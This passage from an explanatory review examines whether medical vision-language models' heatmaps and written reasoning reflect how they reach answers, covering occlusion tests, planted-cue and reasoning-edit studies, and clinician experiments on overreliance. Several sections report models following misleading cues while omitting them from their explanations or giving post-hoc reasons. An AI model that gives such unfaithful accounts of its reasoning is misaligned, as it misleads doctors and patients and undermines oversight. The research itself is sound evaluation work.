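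The team tested heatmaps from MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5 on three public datasets and an extra sample of patients with collapsed lungs. On typical cases, the heatmaps were no more accurate than the templates, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026). When the finding's position or appearance was far from usual, MAIRA-2 and MedGemma did locate it from the image.

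Heatmap tests are more informative when the disease is in an unusual place, because a model that finds the disease and a model that just marks its usual place will then produce different heatmaps. When the disease is in its usual place, their heatmaps will be similar. A hospital testing heatmaps should therefore collect unusual cases on purpose, since an ordinary sample will contain few of them.

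According to The New Indian Express, the heatmaps became less accurate when the team removed diagnostic information. The principal investigator, Syed Faizan, said the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heatmap. If so, the heatmap is like an explanation written after the answer and can't show how the model reached that answer.

Two radiologists also rated heatmaps in a study of 124 cases. MAIRA-2's heatmaps overlapped best with the regions that radiologists had marked, but the two raters preferred MedGemma's. The team suggests that a broader heatmap may be more useful because a radiologist also examines the tissue around an abnormality to judge its extent. Harrison.ai similarly argues in the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) that overlap is the wrong measure, because a model can attend to the correct region without tracing the exact border of the disease.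 That is reasonable, but neither overlap nor a radiologist's preference measures faithfulness.

Harrison.ai also reports that its heatmap changes with the question, highlighting different areas for a collapsed lung and for broken ribs. Templates would do this too, since each condition has its own usual position. The company offers several kinds of heatmap and considers agreement between them more trustworthy than any single one. In Sadanandan and Behzadan's test, though, four methods correlated negatively with causal importance for every version of MedGemma, so several methods can agree and all be misleading.

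### Where the two audits agree and clash

Both audits found that a heatmap can look convincing without showing that the model used signs of the disease. Each needed a control to find this, because a raw overlap score doesn't show how well random boxes or average anatomy would have scored.

The two studies' results for MedGemma-4B seem to conflict. In Hyderabad, the model used the image to locate atypical findings, but in Sadanandan and Behzadan's test on PadChest, its attention covered the disease no better than random boxes. The choice of X-rays may partly explain the difference, since Sadanandan and Behzadan found that MedGemma performed above chance on CheXlocalize. They also averaged over all cases, which could have hidden good performance on a few atypical ones.

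The results are also compatible because the tests measured different things. The Hyderabad team compared heatmaps with radiologists' marks to see whether the heatmaps locate the disease, while the patch test measured whether the marked area affected the answer. MedGemma could find an unusually placed abnormality when generating a heatmap and still base much of its answer on something else.

### What hiding a region can distort

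No real X-ray contains a gray square, so a model may react to the square itself and not to the loss of what was underneath. This is unlikely to explain Sadanandan and Behzadan's main result, because they tried other fills and never got a positive correlation. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, checked for this problem by blacking out the region that seemed most important and then an area of the same size elsewhere. Blacking out the important region lowered the probability of the original answer far more, so the effect wasn't just a reaction to a black box.

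Patch size is a harder problem because the edge of a collapsed lung can run through a dozen patches. If software hides one, the other eleven still show the edge, and the answer may hardly change. Each of the twelve would then get a low causal score even though the model depends on them together. Larger patches reduce this risk but can't show which detail inside them mattered. A causal map is therefore an imperfect reference for judging faithfulness, though a much better one than a radiologist's outline. The controls don't settle how good it is, because the paper gives no correlation between heatmaps and causal scores for the classifiers.

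All the VLMs in both audits were also small open models (8 billion parameters or fewer in Sadanandan and Behzadan's), so the findings may not apply to the largest commercial models. Outsiders can't read those models' attention weights, but they can still hide regions of the image and repeat the question, which takes 256 extra requests per X-ray on a grid like this one.

### Testing methods where the cause is known

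Xiong and colleagues built a test for heatmap methods from cases where they had good evidence of what drove the answer. They kept a question only if it passed three checks:

1. The model answered correctly.
2. When an image editor removed the disease from the radiologists' box, the answer flipped.
3. When the editor changed the rest of the image instead, the answer stayed the same.

They then tried 11 existing methods on six open VLMs, and none reliably marked the box. Each method's score was the overlap between the region it marked and the box, divided by the total area the two covered together. On one dataset, the best existing method scored 39% by marking nearly everything, and marking the whole X-ray would have scored about the same. The method covered 99.9% of the box area, but only 39% of what it marked was inside a box.

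The researchers' own method, MedFocus, first outlines 11 named parts of the chest, such as the left lung and the heart. It then hides each part, and some combinations of parts, and reports which one lowers the probability of the answer most when hidden. It scored 38% on average, compared with about 26% for the three existing methods they adjusted most carefully. Its output is also easier to read than a heatmap because it names a part of the body.

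MedFocus's advantage was largest on the dataset that supplied the 11 parts. On VinDr-CXR, it scored 14.9% and simple occlusion scored 13.6%, so MedFocus may add little when the disease is much smaller than a lung. Few questions passed all three checks (only 2.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B), so the test covers an unusual minority of answers. The low figure is also a reason for caution, because the model was rarely both correct and demonstrably dependent on the region that radiologists had marked.

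### Models that output a location

Some developers train models to give a location as part of the answer. MAIRA-2 can return a phrase with the coordinates of a box, and *MEDIC-AD* (2026) describes a medical VLM that produces its own heatmaps. These matched experts' outlines better than the heatmaps of another model, Citrus-V, on brain, eye, abdominal and chest images. This is good evidence that MEDIC-AD can locate abnormalities, but the test didn't check whether the marked area had influenced the text.

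A box can also show where a body part is without indicating whether it is healthy. *CURE* (2026) reports that when MAIRA-2 was given the name of a body part, such as "left clavicle", it often just repeated the name with coordinates.

General models can also name a location when asked. Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Diagnosis*, found that GPT-5 correctly located 49.7% of findings on chest X-rays and MedGemma 17.7%, compared with 59.9% for a conventional classifier with a heatmap and 80.1% for radiologists. OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5, so the gap may now be smaller.

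Training a model on where radiologists look doesn't necessarily change its heatmaps. Sharma and colleagues used 300 new X-rays to compare models trained with and without the areas that radiologists had traced. The correlation between the model's Grad-CAM maps and the radiologists' attention was 0.083 without the traced areas and −0.004 with them. Either the training didn't change what the model used, or Grad-CAM didn't show the change.

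### Fast estimates of what matters

Hiding regions one by one is too slow for a long chain of thought, where each sentence may depend on a different part of the image. Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, trained a small program to predict the result without doing the experiment. The effect they want to predict for a region is:

effect = log p(word | full image) − log p(word | region blocked)

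If blocking a region lowers the probability of "yes" from 95% to 60%, the effect is log(0.95 / 0.60), or about 0.46. The program learns from 2,000 examples how much importance to give each of the model's sets of attention weights. Training takes about 4.5 hours on one GPU.

Its predictions for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scored 0.72 for agreement with the real effects. Ordinary attention maps, which average the attention weights, scored 0.40, only slightly better than the 0.31 for random guesses. A leading gradient method scored 0.71 but took about 100 times as long. Attention weights do contain information about what matters, but averaging them loses most of it, which also helps explain the failures in Sadanandan and Behzadan's study.

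Kang and colleagues tested the program on mathematics, science, documents, code and general images, but not on X-rays. They trained it on cases where the model's final answer was correct, so it could be less accurate for the wrong answers that a doctor most needs to catch. They block a region by cutting off its visual tokens, but the image encoder has already mixed information from each patch into the others, so some of what the region showed can still reach the answer.

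### Can a heatmap reveal a wrong answer?

A heatmap could be useful without being fully faithful if it looked different when the model was wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on their two classifiers, with more than 300,000 decisions each from hospitals in the United States and Vietnam. They measured how concentrated each heatmap was on the chest. If the chest fills half the image and contains 80% of the heatmap, the score is 0.8 / 0.5, or 1.6. One classifier's typical scores were between 1.55 and 1.67, whether it was right or wrong.

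Adding this score to a system that already used the classifier's confidence to predict errors did not raise its AUROC by more than 0.011 at any hospital. For one classifier, more concentrated heatmaps went with slightly more errors at the hospital that supplied the training data, but with fewer errors in Vietnam. A rule learned at the first hospital therefore made error detection worse at the second.

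Confidence was a better guide to false alarms than heatmap concentration. In Vietnam, 56.6% of that classifier's positive findings were false alarms. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence cut this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heatmaps cut it to 50.3%. At the original hospital, selecting by heatmap raised the false-alarm rate from 63.6% to 64.8%.

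## Written reasoning tested by planted cues and edits

A written explanation gives reasons, so it can seem more informative than a heatmap. A doctor can confirm those reasons on the X-ray without learning whether the model used them to reach its answer.

Researchers have two main ways to test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. In a planted-cue test, they add a cue to the input that pushes the model towards a particular answer, such as a note with a wrong diagnosis, and check whether the explanation mentions the cue. In a reasoning edit, they change a detail in the model's own chain of thought and check whether the answer changes to match.

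### Grading explanations by reading them

It would be easier to have someone read the explanations and grade them. The organizers of a 2025 competition on images from inside the digestive tract planned to have medical professionals and other human experts judge every explanation, according to their task description, *Medico 2025* (2025). *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Gautam, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) reports that this didn't happen at scale and that a language model graded the explanations from 0 to 1 instead.

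Explanations usually scored higher for clarity than for faithfulness. The best team's system scored 0.90 for clarity, 0.74 for faithfulness and 0.61 for completeness. Another team's system scored 0.82 for clarity but only 0.27 for faithfulness and 0.25 for completeness. Explanations did worst on questions about whether an abnormality was present, scoring 0.66 for clarity and 0.06 for faithfulness.

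That last result is hard to interpret. The answers to those questions also scored only 0.10 for correctness, although answers to the same type of question averaged 0.93 in the part of the competition that tested answers alone. The two parts used different grading methods, which may explain much of the gap. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians didn't validate the grades at scale. As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, even a perfect grader couldn't judge faithfulness just by reading.

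### Planted cues in text and images

In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) planted cues in 100 questions about which of two objects in a photograph was closer to the camera. They asked each question twice, once with the cue pointing to the right answer and once to the wrong one. If a model followed the cue both times, the cue had evidently determined its answer. GPT-4.1 then judged whether the explanation relied on the cue, mentioned but dismissed it, or left it out.

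The text cues included a hint that named an answer and asterisks around one of the options. The image cues included a hint written on the picture and a thicker box around one of the objects. Models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for reaching right answers, mentioned the cues much more often than other models, which almost never did. But even these models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, mentioned image cues less often than text cues. They hardly ever mentioned the thickness of a box. This is a concern for radiology, where shortcuts such as chest drains are usually in the image. (OpenAI shows users only a summary of o4-mini's reasoning, so the full version may mention more.)

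Some explanations contained a different warning sign, a reversal in which the conclusion contradicted the reasoning before it. One noted that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. A careful reader could catch such a reversal even if the explanation never mentioned the cue. But reversals were less common with image cues, which models also mentioned least.

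Balasubramanian and colleagues also studied cues that occur naturally. Waterbirds usually appear against water, and models classified birds more accurately when the background matched the type of bird. Depending on the model, 41% to 94% of explanations cited the background. In photographs of celebrities, where blond hair is more common among women, most models judged hair color less accurately for blond men and for women who weren't blond. Yet 11 of the 12 models never gave gender as a reason, and the twelfth did so 1% of the time. The researchers suggest that models mention a cue when it would seem reasonable to rely on it.

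That may be right, but the hair-color result is weaker evidence than it looks. The photographs didn't come in pairs, so nobody knows which answers gender affected. o4-mini was right on 93% of the typical photographs and 86% of the others. Gender may therefore have changed only a small share of its answers, and it would have been correct to leave gender out of the explanations for the rest.

Moll and colleagues (2025) planted cues in questions about chest X-rays, including a fake radiologist's opinion, a leaked answer and a box drawn on the image. *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues, 2026) reports that text cues changed the explanations more than image cues did, and that accuracy did not correlate with explanation quality. A hospital therefore can't assume that the more accurate of two models also gives better explanations.

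In a related test, *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* used software to erase one object, such as a backpack, from each photograph and measured how much the probabilities of the possible answers changed. Faithful explanations should mention the object more often when removing it changes those probabilities more. Across eight open models, this relationship was weak. For reasoning written before the answer, the average correlation was 0.20 on one set of questions and 0.13 on the other. For explanations written after the answer, it was 0.30 and 0.26.

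The later explanations can't have produced the answer, but they may have done better because a model that has already chosen an answer can pick out the objects that fit it. An explanation can thus point to relevant evidence without having played any part in the decision.

### Mentioning a cue and following it anyway

A model may mention a misleading cue and still give the wrong answer it suggests. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colors of polygons. They took 50 scenes that the model had got right and added marks to the image that endorsed a wrong color. Then they added a text hint that endorsed the same wrong color. The table shows how many of the 50 responses fell into each group:

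| Response | Marks in the image only | Marks and text hint |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the suggested wrong answer and mentioned a cue | 4 | 43 |
| Gave the suggested wrong answer without mentioning a cue | 40 | 6 |
| Resisted and mentioned a cue | 3 | 0 |
| Resisted without mentioning a cue | 3 | 1 |

Adding the hint raised the number of errors from 44 to 49, but the number of errors with no mention of a cue fell from 40 to 6. Someone who saw only that mentions rose from 7 to 43 might conclude that the model had become safer. The error count alone doesn't show that most errors now came with a clue that a reader might notice. Researchers therefore need to score both whether the model discloses a cue and whether it resists it, on the same items.

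An explanation can also mention one cue and omit the other. For 35 of the 49 errors made with both cues present, the explanation mentioned only the text hint, and for eight it mentioned the marks in the image. A score that gives credit for mentioning either cue would hide these omissions.

The text hint both pushed the model harder towards the wrong answer and gave it something easy to mention, so the experiment doesn't show that mentioning a cue causes errors. Disclosure also doesn't always improve when errors increase. On photographs with recolored objects, adding the text hint raised the same model's errors from 19 to 57 out of 68, and the model mentioned no cue in at least 49 of those 57.

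Asking models to disclose more didn't reliably help them resist misleading cues. Rahimiakbar and colleagues tried a prompt that asked models to give the visual evidence first and acknowledge any cues. On 40 polygon scenes, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the suggested wrong answer 39 times both with and without the prompt. It failed to acknowledge the cue in six of those errors without the prompt and in none with it. On 65 recolored photographs, the prompt raised the error rate from 83% to 95%. Across 12 combinations of model and task, it increased errors in seven and reduced them in three.

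They also ran small tests on three commercial models from 2026, using misleading cues in both the image and the text:

| Model and task | Questions | Gave the suggested wrong answer | Did so without mentioning a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, comparing pictures | 22 | 19 | 19 |
| GPT-6 Luna, polygons | 34 | 12 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna, recolored photographs | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, comparing pictures | 21 | 19 | 4 |
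| Claude Haiku 5.5, polygons | 36 | 15 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, recolored photographs | 49 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, polygons | 42 | 20 | 0 |

None of these models is its company's strongest, and the samples are too small to rank them. But the results show that newer models still have the problem, and that it depends heavily on the task. GPT-6 Luna followed no cues about recolored photographs but almost every cue when comparing the style or appearance of pictures.

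A hospital could run a similar test on any model it is considering by taking X-rays that the model reads correctly, putting a wrong suspected diagnosis in the request, and counting all four kinds of response. *CheXthought* showed that a misleading history also seems to affect radiologists, so the hospital should give them the same requests for comparison.

### Editing the model's own reasoning

A planted-cue test can reveal that an explanation left something out, but not whether the reasons it did give had any effect. Bhowal and colleagues tested this with a method called CoT-Mediate. They applied it to two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, and based their main results on yes-or-no questions and questions with a few fixed options from VQA-RAD. It works as follows:

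1. The model looks at an image, writes its reasoning and answers the question.
2. GPT-4o-mini changes one clinical detail in the reasoning and states which answer the edited version implies.
3. Software gives the edited reasoning back to the model, along with the original image and question.
4. The researchers check whether the model now gives the implied answer.

An edit is eligible if the answer it implies differs from the one the model gives when it receives its original reasoning in the same way. The Mediation Faithfulness Score (MFS) is then:

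MFS = eligible edits after which the model gives the implied answer / all eligible edits

Suppose the question is "Is the collapsed lung on the left?" The model writes "the edge of the left lung is visible, with air beyond it" and answers "yes". GPT-4o-mini then changes "left" to "right" in the model's reasoning, so that it implies "no". The edit counts towards the score if the model now answers "no". If it still answers "yes", the word "left" evidently didn't decide the answer. A model that gave the implied answer after 120 of 200 such edits would score 60%.

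The researchers gave the edited text back in two ways. They either labeled it as evidence and told the model to rely on it, or inserted it where the model's own reasoning would be, so that the model only had to write the answer. The choice made a large difference for LLaVA-Med:

| Model and type of edit | MFS, edit presented as evidence | MFS, edit inserted as the model's own words |
|---|---|---|
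| LLaVA-Med, all edits | 33.3% | 73.5% |
| MedGemma, all edits | 55.9% | 61.6% |
| LLaVA-Med, whether a finding is present | 42.4% | 86.0% |
| MedGemma, whether a finding is present | 71.9% | 74.3% |
| LLaVA-Med, left or right | 3.4% | 17.2% |
| MedGemma, left or right | 26.3% | 47.4% |

Used alone, the first method would suggest that LLaVA-Med mostly ignores its reasoning, and the second that it mostly follows it. Bhowal and colleagues consider insertion the stronger test, because text labeled as evidence is a claim that the model can weigh and reject. Labeling the text as the model's own had less effect. With the label "your own earlier finding" and no instruction to rely on the text, LLaVA-Med gave the implied answer only 16.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for the label "evidence".

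When GPT-4o-mini rephrased the reasoning without changing any clinical facts, at most 3.3% of answers changed, so the models weren't just reacting to a change in wording.

The results for left and right are worrying because a mistake about the side could lead a doctor to treat the wrong lung. But they come from only 29 edits for LLaVA-Med and 38 for MedGemma. The paper calls these edits the least followed in every setting, although when the researchers inserted the text as MedGemma's own words, the model followed edits about density (38.5%) and location (42.1%) even less often. Some failures may also come from GPT-4o-mini, which decided what each edit implied. For example, changing the side shouldn't change the answer if the question is only whether a lung has collapsed.

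### What a high score can hide

A model that follows its written reasoning isn't necessarily safer, because one invented observation in that reasoning can lead it to a wrong diagnosis. Many of the edits made correct reasoning contradict the X-ray, which the models could still see. When the researchers presented the reasoning as evidence, MedGemma's accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 71.8% with its original reasoning to 47.6% with the edited version, and LLaVA-Med's fell from 57.9% to 52.0%. Both models changed their answers after an edit more often when a gray image replaced the X-ray, so seeing the X-ray reduced the effect of the edits somewhat, but often not enough.

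The score may also partly measure copying. Of the named kinds of clinical detail, both models most often followed edits about whether a finding was present, and those edits nearly state the answer. If the question is whether there is a mass, "There is no mass" is almost the same as "no". LLaVA-Med's reasoning also averaged only 10.7 words, which leaves little room for steps between an observation and a conclusion.

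In another experiment, Rahimiakbar and colleagues took 50 recolored photographs with misleading cues and varied the text that came just before Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer. The model got 3 right when given the reasoning it had written under the influence of the cues, and 30 right when given reasoning it had written without them. It got 38 right when given only its earlier answer. When the researchers kept the reasoning but removed the parts that identified the answer, it got 1 right. The edited reasoning was mostly generic, so this doesn't prove that informative reasoning would be useless. But a study of reasoning edits should include a comparison in which the researchers insert only an answer.

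Balasubramanian and colleagues chose not to edit reasoning, partly because a hidden factor may shape both the reasoning and the answer. A model might arrive at "yes" from the image and then write reasons that fit. Inserting different reasons could still change its answer, even though the original ones had made no difference. The edited text may also be unlike anything the model would write, so the answer could change just because the input is strange.

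Outsiders usually can't run the stronger version of the test on commercial models because it requires control over the text that the model treats as its own. Researchers have that control with open models, but the results for two small ones, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, don't show how closely the strongest models of late 2026 follow their reasoning.

### Why the tests can disagree

Suppose a request form wrongly suggests a collapsed left lung. The form influences the model, which writes that it can see the edge of the left lung with no vessels beyond it, and answers "yes". If someone edits that sentence to say that the lung is fully expanded, the model answers "no". The reasoning passes the edit test because changing it changed the answer, but it fails the planted-cue test because it never mentioned the form. It is also false, because the model described a lung edge that wasn't visible, just as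 models sometimes report findings when no image was supplied.

Conversely, a model might mention the form but answer "yes" regardless of the rest of its reasoning, in which case it would pass the planted-cue test but fail the edit test.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that reasoning isn't unfaithful merely because it leaves out a cue. A language model combines many influences, and any readable account has to leave some out. The reasoning may therefore be incomplete but still show part of how the model reached its answer.

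They tested this on language models without images. In one version, they told the model that a Stanford professor favored a particular answer. They kept cases in which the reasoning didn't mention the professor, then gave that reasoning back with the hint removed from the question. The effect of the hint that passes through the reasoning is:

indirect effect = p(hinted answer | no hint, reasoning written with the hint) − p(hinted answer | no hint, original reasoning)

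If the original reasoning gives the hinted answer a probability of 20%, and the reasoning written with the hint raises it to 45%, the indirect effect is 25 percentage points. The indirect effect of the professor hint was reliably above zero for all three smaller models in the study, on all three sets of questions. So the reasoning helped produce the answer, even though it never mentioned the hint.

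Their other main argument is less convincing. They sampled many explanations for the same question and counted how often at least one mentioned the hint. With the professor hint, one small model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that single explanations are incomplete rather than unfaithful. But if each explanation independently had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. A doctor usually reads only one explanation, which at that rate would leave out the hint 87% of the time. For two less conspicuous kinds of hint, extra attempts made little difference in the smaller models.

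Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) defend the stricter view in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. Zaman and Srivastava were replying to an earlier version of this paper. The paper counts reasoning as faithful only if the stated steps affect the answer, the answer depends on them, the explanation includes every critical cause, and the reasoning is sound. It doesn't require a description of every internal computation. Under this definition, reasoning that omits a decisive hint is unfaithful because it is incomplete, so the dispute is partly about what "faithful" means.

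The practical disagreement concerns how much people may rely on such reasoning without testing it. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, with extra checks for high-stakes fields. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 treated the written reasoning as a real account of how the model works and built a method or safety argument on it.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing cue doesn't make the rest of an explanation worthless, but which cue is missing matters a great deal to the doctor. An explanation can safely leave out that the model recognized the image as an X-ray. If it leaves out that the request form led the model to report a lung edge that isn't there, she loses her best chance of understanding the mistake, whether she calls the explanation unfaithful or incomplete.

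Barez and colleagues also accept that a model may need written reasoning to solve hard problems, and want researchers to test faithfulness task by task. A model may need written steps to compare several scans taken over a year, which would make its answer more likely to depend on them. But it may be able to say whether a single X-ray shows a collapsed lung without writing any steps, so a good faithfulness result on the scan comparison wouldn't show that its written reasons for "yes, 95%" on the X-ray affected that answer.

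## Experiments with people: do explanations and confidence help them catch errors?

Faithfulness tests can show whether an explanation matches how a model reached its answer, but a doctor who reads "yes, 95%" more immediately needs to decide whether to accept the answer. To find out whether explanations and confidence figures help people make that decision, researchers give them a mixture of right and wrong answers from a system and record what they do.

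### What the experiments measure

The simplest measure is how accurate people are when they use the system. This accuracy depends on how often they accept the system's right answers and how often they reject its wrong ones, and one rate can rise while the other falls. Accepting wrong answers is called overreliance, or often automation bias among clinicians, and rejecting right answers is called underreliance.

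Suppose doctors answer 100 yes-or-no questions about X-rays with a system that is right on 80 of them. These invented numbers show what could happen when the software adds a written explanation:

| | Answer alone | Answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (out of 80) | 70 | 78 |
| Wrong answers accepted (out of 20) | 8 | 12 |
| Wrong answers rejected (out of 20) | 12 | 8 |
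| Doctors' accuracy | 82% | 86% |

Accuracy rises by 4 points even though the doctors now accept 12 wrong answers instead of 8. The explanation has just made them more willing to agree, which pays on average because the system is usually right. If p is the share of the system's answers that are right, then for yes-or-no questions:

change in accuracy = p × (change in acceptance of right answers) − (1 − p) × (change in acceptance of wrong answers)

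When the system is right 80% of the time, the explanation raises the doctors' accuracy by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4 points. If the system were right only half the time, the same explanation would lower their accuracy by 5 points.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, dermatologists said they trusted a system more, and felt surer of their own diagnoses, when it explained its answers, but this doesn't show that they caught more of its errors. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) became more confident as they saw first an AI's answer and then its explanation. Their accuracy was 49.8% after the answer and 48.8% after the explanation, well below the 76% that the researchers had told them the AI achieved in the past.

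### Laypeople judging moles

An experiment with 623 members of the public produced much the same pattern as the invented table. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked each person to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in 12 photographs. People answered with and without help from an image classifier that was right about 10 of the 12. GPT-4V, an early VLM from OpenAI, wrote explanations of the classifier's predictions for one group. The table shows how much the help changed people's accuracy, in percentage points:

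| What people saw | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images with the same diagnosis | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations helped people most when the classifier was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, they added 4.8 points in the first case and subtracted 6.5 in the second. They helped overall because the classifier was right five times out of six. If those effects stayed the same, people would do better without the explanations once the classifier's accuracy fell below about 58%.

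GPT-4V rarely invented signs of disease. More often, it applied real diagnostic criteria to ambiguous features. For a harmless but irregular mole that the classifier had called melanoma, it wrote, "The shape of one half does not match the other half". A layperson can look at the mole and agree without knowing that harmless moles can also look like this.

### Clinicians and a biased classifier

A randomized experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023 tested whether clinicians, who know more about what a sensible explanation looks like, would notice a bad one. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of patients with respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked them to judge how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. For six of the patients, the clinicians also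 saw ratings from a classifier that had analyzed the X-ray, and half of the clinicians saw heatmaps with the ratings.

For three of those six patients, the ratings came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One model gave anyone aged 80 or older a high likelihood of pneumonia, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. That model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

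Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The ordinary model raised this to 75.9%, or 77.4% with heatmaps. The biased models lowered it to 61.7%, and adding heatmaps raised it only to 63.9%. That difference was not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps could have recovered more than half of the loss or made it slightly worse. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reported that two-thirds of the participants hadn't known AI could be systematically biased against some groups of patients. Someone who doesn't expect a model to judge by age has little reason to wonder why a heatmap highlights the bones. Clinicians who knew about the problem, or who used the same model for months, might do better.

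*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons in which heatmaps also added little. The surgeons read 25 brain MRI scans and were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, so the published evidence on explanations for clinicians is weaker than one might expect from the number of papers.

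### Text, heatmaps or both

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared heatmaps with explanations that a small VLM wrote from the X-ray. The 85 participants were medical students and doctors who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays: 20 with only the AI's finding (such as pneumonia), 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The AI's finding was right 70% of the time.

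Averaged over all cases, the type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw text alone were 6.2 points less accurate than with heatmaps alone and 7.3 points less accurate than with text and heatmaps together. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, they were more accurate with text alone than with either alternative. Both results occurred because participants agreed with the AI more often when they saw text alone (67.3% of the time, against an average of 63.8% for the other versions).

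On average, participants also ranked the version with text explanations first and the one with heatmaps last, below the version with no explanation. They thought the heatmap version was 17% less accurate than the text version, although all four versions were equally accurate. A hospital that chose between these designs by asking its doctors which they preferred would have picked the text version, which led to the most overreliance.

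Three radiologists had rated how factually correct each explanation was. Relatively accurate explanations were harmful when the AI's finding was wrong, making people 10.1% more likely to agree with it than if they had seen no explanation. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and an explanation the radiologists had rated highly misled participants into agreeing.

Text and a heatmap together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation, but only when correct findings had good explanations and wrong findings had bad ones. Nobody can select those cases in advance, so the study is only a weak reason to show an explanation at all. It does give good reason to prefer text with a heatmap to text alone.

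### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

The best evidence for written explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026), by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short description and one or two CT or MRI scans. The radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list. GPT-4 produced advice in three formats from the same text and scans, and each radiologist saw one format or no advice.

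| | Short answer | Five ranked diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first diagnosis) | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy, compared with no advice | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Followed GPT-4 when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

(The ranges cover cases where the explanation was correct and cases where it wasn't.)

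Step-by-step reasoning beat the short answer by 7.2 points and the ranked list by 9.7. The first difference is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 14.2 points.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists assess whether GPT-4 was right. That fits the comparison with the ranked list, where radiologists followed wrong first diagnoses more than twice as often as they followed wrong advice with reasoning. They suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. But radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with the short answer. The reasoning's 7.2-point advantage over the short answer must therefore have come from the cases where GPT-4 was right. GPT-4 was right in 16 of 20 cases with reasoning and 15 with the short answer, and that extra case could account for up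 to about 5 of the 7.2 points.

The researchers tried to correct for this. Step-by-step reasoning kept a significant advantage when they controlled for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. It had no significant advantage when they kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or wrong, though this removed many of the cases where advice could have made a difference. GPT-4 alone also outperformed the radiologists in every group. When a model is more accurate than the people it advises, they gain a lot by agreeing more often with its right answers, so an experiment can show a large benefit from explanations that don't help people catch any more errors.

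### People who cannot see the image

The radiologists could look at the scans for themselves. A blind person asking about a photograph can't, and neither can someone who receives only the text from a software agent. He and colleagues simulated this situation by showing people a question, a VLM's answer and its explanation, but not the image. Participants then said whether the answer was right, wrong or impossible to judge. The researchers wanted to know whether a score for the quality of the explanation would help, and they combined two:

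visual fidelity = share of the explanation's claims about the image that a second model confirms by looking at it

contrastiveness = support for the given answer / total support for all the possible answers

For example, the explanation for "Noon" mentioned a clock without giving the time. The second model confirmed half of its claims, so its visual fidelity was 0.50. With the answers masked, a language model gave a probability of 0.98 that the explanation supported "noon", 0.72 that it supported "afternoon" and 0.01 that it supported "morning". Contrastiveness was therefore 0.98 divided by the three probabilities' sum of 1.71, which is 0.57. Multiplying the two scores gives about 0.29, which is low even though the explanation is fluent.

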